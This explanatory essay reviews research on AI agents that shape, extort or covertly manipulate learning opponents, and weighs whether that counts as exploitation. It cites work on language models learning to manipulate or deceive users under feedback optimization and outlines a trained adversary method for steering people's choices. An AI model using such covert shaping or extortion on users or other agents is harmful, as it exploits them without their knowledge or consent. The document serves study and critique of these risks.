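Planning for an opponent's response may be harder than understanding the opponent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that language-model negotiators given information about their opponent's preferences modelled those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals. A shaper would also have to anticipate how its opponent's behaviour will change, and act on that several rounds ahead.

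Making models better at adapting could make them easier to shape. Liu and colleagues improved their agents' results by adding a second model that imitates the opponent's average past behaviour. The agent tests offers against this imitation and chooses the one that does best. Like a naive learner, the agent treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed. The method approximates a no-regret learning rule, which an opponent may still be able to steer.

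*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning models can learn to predict their opponents and respond optimally, and so approach equilibrium play in an endlessly repeated game. This would not protect them from a committed extortioner, since the optimal response to extortion is full cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained to find best responses in context are vulnerable to extortion, and also examines what happens when both players are extortioners.

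## What happens when two extorting agents meet?

Two extorting agents can push each other into cooperation, as long as both are still learning. Fixed extortioners earn only P from each other, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. But an extortioner's opponent earns more by giving in, so a learning extortioner can also gain by giving in to another one. In some experiments this led both agents to full cooperation, but in others both kept holding out for the larger share and scored badly.

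### Why an extortioner gains by giving way

A player stuck in mutual defection with an extortioner gains by cooperating occasionally, whether it is a naive learner or another extortioner. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use (2, 1, 0 and −1), suppose X and Y both extort with χ = 3 by playing (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0). If Y cooperates once after mutual defection, X cooperates in the next round with probability 5/7, then Y does with the same probability, and they continue taking turns until one of them fails to cooperate. On average, the exchange earns Y 7/8 of a point and X 21/8. X gets three times as much as Y, but Y still earns more than it did by defecting. X would also gain by making the first move. Each agent therefore has a reason to soften its strategy, provided that it aims to raise its own score even if it falls behind the other.

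### Learning to extort first

Lu and colleagues got two M-FOS agents to cooperate by first training them against naive learners. Two M-FOS agents that learn against each other from scratch are two independent learners in the larger game between strategies, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. The researchers therefore paired each agent with a naive learner with probability λ, and with another M-FOS agent otherwise. They lowered λ from 1 to 0, slowly enough for the agents to keep playing close to their best against the current mix of opponents.

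By the end, the two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, or 0.99 when normalised, and played something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game they averaged 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two ordinary learners. Cooperating with each other earned them less than half of the 44.26 that M-FOS earned by exploiting a naive learner in that game.

Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation for why this order of training works. In their first experiments, each strategy was a list of five probabilities, and a program calculated exactly how a naive learner would change in response. Learning-aware agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the agents began as defectors. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

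Agents that met both naive learners and each other throughout training learned to cooperate with each other, while those that met only each other fell into mutual defection.

In a mixed group, each agent's gradient is a weighted sum of two parts that pull in different directions:

- **Games against naive learners** pull the agent away from defection and towards extortion, because the agent earns more if the learner has some reason to cooperate.
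- **Games against other learning-aware agents** pull it away from extortion and towards cooperation. The other agent keeps the same strategy for the whole series of games, so the agent can't shape it there and can only respond to it. The best response to extortion is to cooperate.

Without naive learners, the first incentive disappears. The agent never sees anyone learn during its games, so it has no evidence that defection teaches others to defect. It ends up defecting for the same reason a naive learner does.

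Naive learners create a strong enough incentive to deviate that mutual defection stops being an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues found that a constant defector in a mixed group has a reason to change only one of its five probabilities, the probability of cooperating after DC (it defected and the other player cooperated). Raising this probability rewards learners that cooperate.

Two agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other. Shaping naive learners gives an agent no reason to cooperate on the first move. The pressure to do so came from the agents' games with each other, and when it took effect, they switched to cooperation fairly abruptly.

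Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in a mixed group either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to a somewhat different strategy that shapes naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

### Learning from play alone

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) is the training rule that Meulemans and colleagues developed for agents that see only the moves. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and averages over them before it updates. With 16 games in a batch, a move in one game has only a sixteenth of the weight in the update, but the update changes how the learner plays in all 16 next games. COALA-PG credits each move with the agent's later rewards in every parallel game and scales down the reward from the current game to match. The rule used to train M-FOS leaves out this scaling, so in this example it counts the current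 game 16 times too heavily, and the incentive to shape the learner has little effect on training.

Each agent was a recurrent neural network that could remember 20 successive games of ten rounds with the same opponent. Four of these agents trained together, and three quarters of their opponents were naive learners. No agent was told which kind of opponent it was facing. The agents learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other. When the same network trained with the M-FOS rule instead, the whole group ended up defecting.

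M-FOS agents cooperated when their partners were better shapers. In a further experiment, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents each played only against naive learners and agents of the other type. When the two types met, COALA-PG averaged 0.850 and M-FOS averaged 0.853, where mutual cooperation would give each agent 1. COALA-PG had moved M-FOS out of defection but did not get a larger share.

### Who cleans the river

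Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, a game in which cooperation takes many coordinated moves. Two players move around a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple earns 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and every dirty cell lowers the chance of a new apple by a third, so no apples grow once three cells are dirty. Cleaning the river earns no points, so each player is tempted to leave it to the other. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five time steps.

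COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning than the agents did, and to zap less. Yet the naive learners earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods. The river was cleaner, more apples grew, and the two players' cleaning times were closer to equal. The comparison doesn't include two naive learners playing together, so it doesn't show whether naive learners gained from playing with a shaper at all.

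When COALA-PG agents trained in mixed groups, they earned more from playing each other than agents trained with the other methods did. They also shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less.

### Agents that play both parts

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to supply the naive learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by several of the same researchers, describes a set-up that doesn't need separate naive learners. Its agents learn at two speeds. Within a game of 100 rounds, an agent adapts to its opponent using its memory of earlier rounds. Between games, training changes its weights. An agent can therefore be easy to extort within a game while it learns to extort others over many games.

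Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with randomly chosen probabilities, with no information about which it was facing. The researchers trained agents with either A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or a new method called predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network predicts future moves and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds, and favours moves that lead to better results. With either method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

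The researchers then tested the explanation one step at a time:

1. **Varied opponents produce adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random memory-one players. No single strategy is best against all of these, so the agent learned to recognise how its opponent played and switch to the best response within the game.
2. **Adaptation makes an agent extortable.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted during a game.
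3. **Mutual extortion drives cooperation.** They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within a game, each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates then reinforced this from game to game.

The extortion in the second step varied in strength. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25 a round, close to the 1.29 that an extortioner with χ = 3 would earn from a full cooperator. Its victim averaged at most 0.75, since a pair can't earn more than 2 a round between them. The PPI extortioner averaged only about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

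The third step worked reliably only with PPI. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The agents' earlier training may also have mattered. The A2C extortioner started from random weights and had met only one opponent, so it had little reason to learn to adapt. The PPI agents had first trained on 200,000 games between random memory-one players.

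Two changes to the full experiment each led to mutual defection. One was to remove the random players, which left the agents no reason to learn to adapt. The other was to tell each agent at the start of a game whether its opponent was another learner and, if not, exactly which strategy the opponent would use. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out its opponent's behaviour from the play, so its opponent has much less adaptation to exploit.

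### When both agents keep pushing

LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by how each agent models its opponent. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with the opponent's current strategy and then takes one or more learning steps. After a few steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the real opponent, so LOLA's gradient pushes the agent both towards extortion and towards cooperating with an extortioner. After many steps, the simulated learner has little in common with the real opponent, and the gradient pushes only towards extortion.

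In tests, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but scored low when they looked many steps ahead. The low scores came from the agents trying to extort each other, not from constant defection. When the researchers froze an agent trained with 20 look-ahead steps and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted the learner. The LOLA pairs scored better when the researchers added the ordinary gradient, which responds to the other agent's actual strategy. They gave this gradient 60% of the weight for agents with 20 look-ahead steps.

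In the game of Chicken, agents lose much more if both hold out. In the version Lu and colleagues used, a player who swerves while the other goes straight loses 1 point, and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. The table shows each player's average score when two agents of the same kind meet.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | −1.98 | 0.00 |
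| LOLA | −1.09 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −0.01 |

The two players' scores in Chicken add up to zero unless they crash, so a score of −85.96 means that the LOLA agents crashed about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues report that a LOLA agent typically starts going straight after a single update, to try to make the other player swerve. It scored 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1. Against another LOLA agent, going straight usually led to a crash, although either agent could have gained 99 points by swerving. Naive learners avoided this problem because they responded to what the other player was currently doing.

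*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of LOLA on the same payoffs and found that the crashes depend on the details of the algorithm. The original version, which estimates the effect of the other agent's next step with a straight-line approximation, crashed. A version that calculates the effect exactly learned to swerve, at least when it assumed that the other agent takes large steps. The formula that Lu and colleagues give for LOLA is the exact one, so the approximation may not be the only cause of the crashes.

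### Pushing on a tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrate the same problem in a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. They want their forces to cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards than backwards. Each tries to minimise its own loss:

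first rider's loss = (x + y)² − 2x

second rider's loss = (x + y)² − 2y

The game's stable points are those where x + y = 1, and the two losses then average 0. Two LOLA agents can't stay there. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to ease off, and they can settle only where

x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

Here α is the size of a learning step. With α = 0.1, x + y is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9, which is what Letcher and colleagues observed over 300 runs. They call this behaviour "arrogant".

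In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of agent mostly learned tit-for-tat. A player there gets the other to cooperate by rewarding cooperation, so its attempt to shape the other includes some cooperation of its own. In Chicken and on the tandem, however, a player gets the other to yield by refusing to yield, and both lose if both refuse.

Letcher and colleagues reduced the arrogance by turning down the shaping part of the gradient when it works against the rest. Their agents reached an average loss of 0 in the tandem game and still learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. But the method failed when Willi and colleagues tried it in Chicken, where the agents crashed into each other.

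A LOLA agent wrongly assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, and earlier work had suggested that this mistake causes the arrogance. Willi and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that correctly predict each other's updates. These agents did better in some games. In a version of the ultimatum game, they were the only ones tested that consistently reached an even split when the agents assumed large learning steps. But Willi and colleagues also proved that agents with correct predictions can still move away from the stable points of the tandem game, so an accurate model of the other agent is not enough to prevent arrogance.

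Adding levels of reasoning about the other agent doesn't solve the problem either. Foerster and colleagues asked whether LOLA would start an arms race, in which each agent anticipates the other's anticipation. Lu and colleagues report that Foerster's team found no gain from going one level deeper than a LOLA opponent. In the tandem game, extra levels can make matters worse. Willi and colleagues show that with α = 1, part of the agents' learning step doubles with every added level, so the calculation never converges.

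### Which meetings end in cooperation

An extorting agent needs to respond to how the other agent actually plays, as well as to the influence it expects to have. LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps gave too little weight to the other's actual play, and adding the ordinary gradient helped. The agents also need experience with someone they can extort, or they may never leave mutual defection. M-FOS agents still cooperated after the schedule removed the naive learners, which suggests that agents need this experience mainly at the start. However, that result comes from simple games, and cooperation can break down later, as it did in the A2C pairs that relapsed.

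The two agents should also be able to plan about equally far ahead. M-FOS, which plans much further ahead than LOLA, pushed LOLA's payoff below that of mutual defection in one of its two versions. Meulemans and colleagues expect that COALA-PG would also extort LOLA, because a LOLA agent changes as quickly as a naive learner. They didn't run that test because they thought it would be unfair to LOLA.

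Naive learners are exploited in the first stage, and the exploitation doesn't end when the extorting agents cooperate with each other. In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 1.29 from a full cooperator, who earns 0.43. Two cooperating agents earn 1 each. An agent that can tell its opponents apart therefore has no selfish reason to treat a naive learner as well as it treats another extorting agent, and the COALA-PG agents learned to treat the two differently.

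In these experiments, the naive learners were temporary copies that the program discarded. Whether such a learner has been wronged is a separate question. The in-context experiment has no separate naive learners. Early in training, its agents try to extort each other at the start of each game, so each is both extortioner and target until they learn to cooperate.

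## When does shaping a learner become exploitation?

Shaping becomes exploitation when the shaper gains by making the learner worse off, but people can reasonably disagree about what to compare the learner's payoff with. A learner that gives in to an extortioner with χ = 3 earns more than it would from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation, so it is worse off only if mutual cooperation is the right comparison.

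Influencing a learner is not enough to make shaping exploitative. Teachers choose exercises for their effect on what a pupil learns, employers offer bonuses to change how people work, and a tit-for-tat player teaches a naive learner to cooperate by copying the learner's last move.

A naive learner in these experiments is a few probabilities or a small model, and losing points does not obviously harm it. Its score matters morally when the score represents someone's interests, for example when the learner acts on a person's behalf. The comparisons below assume that the score represents someone's interests.

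### Five tests and five cases

Work on exploitation, coercion and manipulation suggests five questions to ask about a case of shaping:

- Does the learner earn less than it would have without the shaper?
- Does it earn less than it could have guaranteed itself?
- Does it get an unfair share of what the two players gain?
- Did the shaper succeed through a flaw in the learner's way of learning, which the learner would correct if it saw it?
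- Did the shaper influence the learner covertly or without its consent?

The table applies them to five cases, and each "yes" counts towards exploitation. Scores are normalised. In the stag hunt, 0 means both players hunt hare and 1 means both hunt stag.

| Case | Shaper, learner | Worse off than without the shaper? | Below its guarantee? | Unfair share? | Flaw it would correct? | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
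| ZD extortion, χ = 3, against a full cooperator | 1.36, 0.45 | No | No | Yes | No, if the shaper's strategy is fixed | Yes |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | 1.49, −0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model shaper, prisoner's dilemma | 1.48, −0.45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model shaper, stag hunt | 0.99, 0.99 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| CleanUp-lite | No comparable scores | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Yes |

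M-FOS and the language-model shaper exploit their learners in the prisoner's dilemma by every test. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' stag hunt, the learner gained as much as the shaper, and the shaping could be called exploitative only under the covertness test. ZD extortion is the disputed case, because the learner gains 0.45 but the shaper gains three times as much.

CleanUp-lite is hard to classify without scores for two naive learners playing together. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as exploiting the naive learners. The naive learners did more of the cleaning, but they earned more than they did with other trained partners.

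### Worse off than what?

Any test based on harm needs a baseline, and several are available. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They point out that the simplest baseline, the person's initial state, works badly because people change anyway, and many changes are good for them.

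In the prisoner's dilemma, too, whether extortion leaves a learner worse off depends on the comparison. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who choose at random average 2.25 each. A learner that starts this way and later earns 1.91 against an extortioner is doing worse than it did at the start, but better than the 1 it would have earned against another naive learner.

A better baseline is what would have happened without the shaper, but this is ambiguous too. For a recommender system, which chooses what a user sees, Carroll and colleagues ask whether "without the system" means random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all. In a game, another player has to take the shaper's place. The learner would probably earn 1 with another naive learner, could earn 3 with a tit-for-tat player, and could earn 5 by defecting against a partner who always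 cooperates. The table uses another naive learner because the experimenters ran that control.

The guarantee test doesn't require this choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed payoff is the payoff for mutual defection. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other too, so the two tests usually agree.

The guarantee test and the comparison with naive learners give different results in Chicken. The language-model shaper's learner earned 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it could have secured by always swerving, but naive learners averaged 2 against each other. The shaper took away the learner's chance of getting the better role. The guarantee test misses this loss, and it misses more in games where a player can guarantee itself very little.

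### The case for a welfare test

The first two tests concern only the learner's welfare, as measured by its score. The practical case for them is strong because an outsider can check them from the scores and a control run, without deciding what is fair or what a learner would have agreed to.

If extorting a learner is wrong but refusing to cooperate with it is not, an extortioner could improve its conduct by defecting in every round. That would cut the learner's score from 1.91 to 1. It seems odd to call this a moral improvement when it leaves the learner, the only party with a complaint, worse off.

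But the extortioner could also play tit-for-tat, which would lower its own score by 0.73 points a round and raise the learner's by 1.09. Someone can object to extortion without preferring constant defection. Their objection is that the extortioner could have offered the learner much better terms while giving up less than the learner gained.

A welfare test can also separate cases that look morally alike. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of M-FOS with the same objective. One left the naive learner at −0.14 and the other left it at 0.31, so by the welfare tests the first exploited the learner and the second helped it. Yet each version took as much as it had learned to take, and the learner avoided a loss in the second case only because that version was less effective.

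Welfare tests identify the worst cases well. A learner that ends below its guaranteed payoff has lost something on almost any account, and in the prisoner's dilemma the shaper's gain came partly from that loss. Passing a welfare test is much weaker evidence that the shaper treated the learner well.

### Gaining from an unfair deal

Philosophers have long discussed deals that seem exploitative even though both sides gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Using someone's weakness can be fair, as when a chess player attacks a gap in the opponent's defence. M-FOS exploits a learner in the same way when it wins at matching pennies by anticipating the learner's next move. This would be hard to call unfair if both sides had entered the game to win.

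The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both the hiker and the seller are better off than with no sale, but the hiker is worse off than with a sale at a fair price. ZD extortion has the same structure. At χ = 3, the learner gets 0.91 points a round more than under mutual defection, but 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation.

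A fair sale is hard to define. The obvious definition is an equal split of the gain, which fits some cases well. Suppose an employee who needs $2 an hour to live produces $10 an hour for an employer who pays $3. The job creates a gain of $8 an hour, of which the employer takes $7 and the employee gets $1, so the extortion factor is 7.

The equal-split rule gives the wrong answer in the desert example. If the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the hiker receives 99.9% of the gain, so the rule implies that the hiker is exploiting the seller. An extortion factor above 1 is therefore not a general definition of unfairness, though it works in the prisoner's dilemma.

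John Nash's bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the alternative to a deal is mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives a product of 2 × 2 = 4. Extortion at χ = 3 gives 2.73 × 0.91, or about 2.5, so mutual cooperation is better by this measure.

A common objection to Nash's method is that it takes the alternative to a deal as given, even if an injustice produced it. A burglary victim who sells a phone cheaply may have a weak bargaining position because of the burglary. Similarly, an extortioner partly creates its victim's alternative by refusing to cooperate after mutual defection.

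Wertheimer defines a fair price as the one that a hypothetical competitive market would set, without undue pressure or unequal information. In a market with equal numbers of extortioners and learners, all free to change partners, a learner facing χ = 3 could leave for a partner offering χ = 2. This competition would tend to push the split towards equality. In the student experiment, by contrast, only some participants could replace their partners, and nearly half of those who could became extortioners.

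Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer's test depends only on the terms of the deal, not on how well off the two sides are otherwise. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds the test too conservative. In her view, exploiters profit from other people's unmet basic needs when they ought to help meet them. That view hardly applies to a learner with no needs, but it could matter a great deal for a person whose income depends on the learner's score.

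These accounts disagree about the water and wage cases but mostly agree about the prisoner's dilemma, because the two players have identical choices and payoffs, so neither has a claim to a larger share. Extortion also wastes part of the available gain. The fairness test therefore has a firm basis in this game, but it will be harder to apply where the two sides contribute different things.

The economist John Roemer's test for exploitation doesn't require judging individual deals. Roughly, a group is exploited if it would do better by leaving society, while the group that dominates it would do worse. The result depends on what the group may take with it. Feudal serfs would have done better if they had left with only their own land and labour.

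M-FOS's victim resembles the serf because it would gain by leaving to play another naive learner. A ZD extortioner's victim would lose by leaving, since two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. It would gain only if it also brought a way to sustain cooperation with its new partner. The extortioner arguably profits from being the only player able to sustain cooperation.

### A threat or an offer?

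The word "extortion" suggests coercion, which philosophers usually connect with threats. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion set the terms of the modern debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his account, P coerces Q when P, aiming to keep Q from doing something, credibly tells Q that doing it will bring a bad consequence, and Q refrains partly for that reason.

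Press and Dyson's extortioner does not meet these conditions against a naive learner. It tells the learner nothing, and the learner has no beliefs about how the extortioner will respond to its moves. A player with a theory of mind might interpret the extortioner's moves as a threat. The same strategy could then coerce one opponent but not another, even if both get the same score.

Whether it is a threat depends again on the baseline, because a threat leaves someone worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer leaves them better off if they accept. The next table shows what Y earns against different players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

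| X's strategy | Y always cooperates | Y always defects | Extortion looks, by comparison, like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 1.91 | 1 | – |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | an offer |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | a worse offer |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | a threat |

Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. Naive learners normally defect against each other, so extortion is an offer by this standard, but it looks more like a threat among people who usually cooperate.

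The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to this baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. Moving from tit-for-tat to extortion is the same kind of change, because it lowers what Y gets for cooperating from 3 to 1.91 and leaves the payoff for defecting at 1.

The comparison with tit-for-tat also shows that the main objection to extortion concerns fairness rather than coercion. Both strategies hold a constant defector to a payoff of 1, so they penalise defection equally. Most philosophers accept some coercion, for example in law enforcement and in bringing up children, and few people would object to tit-for-tat. Extortion differs from tit-for-tat in how little it rewards cooperation.

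*Coercive Wage Offers* argues that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom. This is only a weak objection to extortion, because the learner has the same moves available as it does against tit-for-tat. Greedier extortioners exert less pressure, because the learner loses less by refusing to cooperate with them.

### Influence that the learner can't see

"Manipulation" better describes what trained shapers do to naive learners. Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems according to whether the system has an incentive to change people, intends to change them, does so covertly, and causes harm.

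Trained shapers clearly have an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues say this incentive exists when a system can affect its own reward by changing someone else, as M-FOS can through the learner's updates. They add that a longer planning horizon creates more opportunities for manipulation, which fits M-FOS's advantage over LOLA.

A system has intent in this sense if one can understand it as planning for how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One proposed check is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. SHAPER changed its policy in an experiment described earlier, switching to defection once the learner had stopped updating. Press and Dyson's extortioner would keep the same strategy, so any intent belongs to whoever chose that strategy.

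A manipulator also doesn't have to aim to cause harm. Carroll and colleagues cite the view that pursuing a goal while being reckless about the means is enough. That describes a shaper whose training rewards only its own score.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't assent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

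By these standards, every naive learner in the table is subject to covert influence, because its update rule treats the other player as fixed. That includes the stag hunt learner, which gained as much as the shaper. Covertness alone therefore can't distinguish exploitation from help. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

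Disclosure doesn't make extortion fair either. The Chinese students who knew they were playing a machine for 500 rounds gave in to extortion more, and the split remained three to one.

### The case for an autonomy test

The best reason to care about hidden influence is that people can't resist or consent to influence they don't know about. This is true even when the result is good for them. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Carroll and colleagues note that some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement.

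Applied strictly, this reasoning would rule out too much. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. Students can also ask for this kind of influence. Consent to being shaped for a known purpose seems to answer most of the objection.

A naive learner can't consent, but we can ask whether it would behave differently if it understood what was happening. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this with the learner that could see M-FOS's next strategy. Against that learner, M-FOS fell back on a strategy close to ZD extortion. A full cooperator would earn about 0.43 from such an extortioner, compared with the ordinary learner's −0.14.

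The learner did worse than it would have under mutual defection because of a flaw in how it learned, and foresight removed that loss. The split stayed unequal, though, because giving in was still the learner's best response. A learner could therefore correct every mistake and still be treated unfairly, so the flaw test can't replace the fairness test.

When the learner is a person, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking beforehand how that person would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Neither answer is conclusive. A platform may have a financial interest in ignoring what users say they want, and the system has already changed anyone who approves afterwards.

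### The Good Shepherd

Shaping can also aim to benefit the learners. Balaguer and colleagues used their method, the Good Shepherd, to design rules for sharing money in a group. Four participants each receive an endowment and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the shaper, called a mechanism, divides it among them.

If the mechanism divides the pool equally, a participant who contributes 1 unit gets back only 0.4 units. Each participant then earns more by contributing nothing, although the group would be 60% richer if everyone contributed everything. The researchers trained the mechanism to maximise the participants' average welfare over ten steps of their learning. It achieved higher welfare than four alternatives, which divided the pool equally, at random, or in proportion to contributions (measured in two ways).

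The trained mechanism also outperformed the alternatives with people. The researchers recruited 236 groups of four online, and one participant in each group received at least twice as much as any of the others. Participants' bonuses depended on their returns. However, the researchers had to exclude 39% of the responses because people had dropped out.

On most philosophical accounts, an exploiter must benefit from the exploitation. This mechanism had no reward apart from the participants' welfare, so it did not exploit them in that sense. It could still have treated some of them unfairly, because a participant who contributes could get back less than they put in, while one who contributes nothing keeps at least the original endowment. An objective that counts only average welfare allows this if the others gain more than that participant loses, and the reported averages don't show whether it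 happened.

All participants gave informed consent to the experiment, and a tutorial explained the game and the payments. But consent to rules is weaker than consent to the purpose they were chosen for. The purpose matters here because Balaguer and colleagues used the same algorithm in two-player games to maximise the mechanism's own return. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned significantly more from a learner than any alternative they tested. An institution could switch from serving its members to profiting from them by changing what the algorithm maximises, and members who saw only the rules might not notice.

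## Who is at risk outside the laboratory?

Learners are most exposed to exploitation by shaping when they deal repeatedly with the same party, learn from those dealings and can't easily go elsewhere. People who use AI assistants and recommendation feeds every day come closest to this. The evidence that anyone exploits them this way is indirect, because the closest experiments used paid volunteers or simulated users. Weaker AI agents already get worse deals from stronger ones, but the trials so far show a difference in bargaining skill, not shaping.

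### What a shaper needs

The laboratory results depended on four conditions:

- The two sides meet many times. M-FOS, for example, faced each learner for 100 episodes.
- The learner changes because of these meetings and carries the change into later ones.
- The shaper can see how the learner responds, and its training rewards results over many meetings. A fixed extortioner doesn't need to watch, as long as whoever chose its strategy had the long run in mind.
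- The learner can't leave cheaply, or doesn't want to.

| Learner | What changes in it | Who could shape it | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model retrained on its conversations | Its weights | Users who coordinate and compare successive versions | The developer filters the data or stops using it |
| An agent with a lasting memory | The record it consults | A partner it deals with often | Its owner clears the memory or changes partner |
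| Pricing or bidding software | Its estimate of what pays | A rival in the same market | Its owner switches off the learning or leaves the market |
| A person using an assistant, feed or game | Habits, beliefs and preferences | The company that runs the service | The person stops using it |

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites documented cases of developers retraining a released language model on its users' reactions. A model trained this way is close to a naive learner, since each update raises its approval score and treats users' reactions as fixed. But each user supplies a tiny part of the data and rarely learns what effect it had, so a user acting alone would struggle to shape a shared model.

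Personal memory removes this dilution. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could teach a model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their profile. But memory doesn't guarantee learning. In the negotiations between Gemini agents described earlier, a record of past deals usually made little difference to the results.

Firms in a market interact repeatedly and can see their effects on each other by watching prices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Bots this simple react to a rival without learning from it.

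Adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, the software raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition, probably because the algorithms learned to keep prices high together. If so, the stations gained at drivers' expense. Higher margins don't show whether one algorithm was steering another or both were simply adapting.

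### Adversaries trained on models of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built shapers and tested them on people. Training a shaper directly on people would take far too many games, so they trained it on a model of human behaviour:

1. They recorded people's choices in a task with no adversary.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
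3. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it.
4. They tested the adversary on new participants, whom they recruited online.

| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's target in 70% of trials |
| Responding to one signal and ignoring another | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
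| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

In the first task, participants earned a cent each time they chose a square that carried a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't put more on its target square. It rewarded the target square often at first, then only occasionally. It placed the other square's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to choose that square, so the participant never saw most of them.

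These tactics worked only on the kind of learner they were designed for. When the researchers tested the adversary designed for humans against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time. When they tested the adversary trained against Q-learning on the model of human choices, the model chose the target 58% of the time. Anyone who wants to shape people's choices this way therefore needs data on how people respond, which large online services routinely collect.

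The second task shows less about shaping. Participants had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary fixed the order of the signals in advance, without seeing how the participant was responding. It put more of the rare signals late in the task, when people make more mistakes, and so exploited lapses of attention.

The investment task comes closest to the exploitation that M-FOS learned. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could pass some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned large amounts early on, which encouraged people to invest more. It then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

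A second adversary, trained to equalise the two sides' total earnings, left a smaller gap between those earnings in games with another 155 people. As with the Good Shepherd, changing the objective was enough to make the same method fairer.

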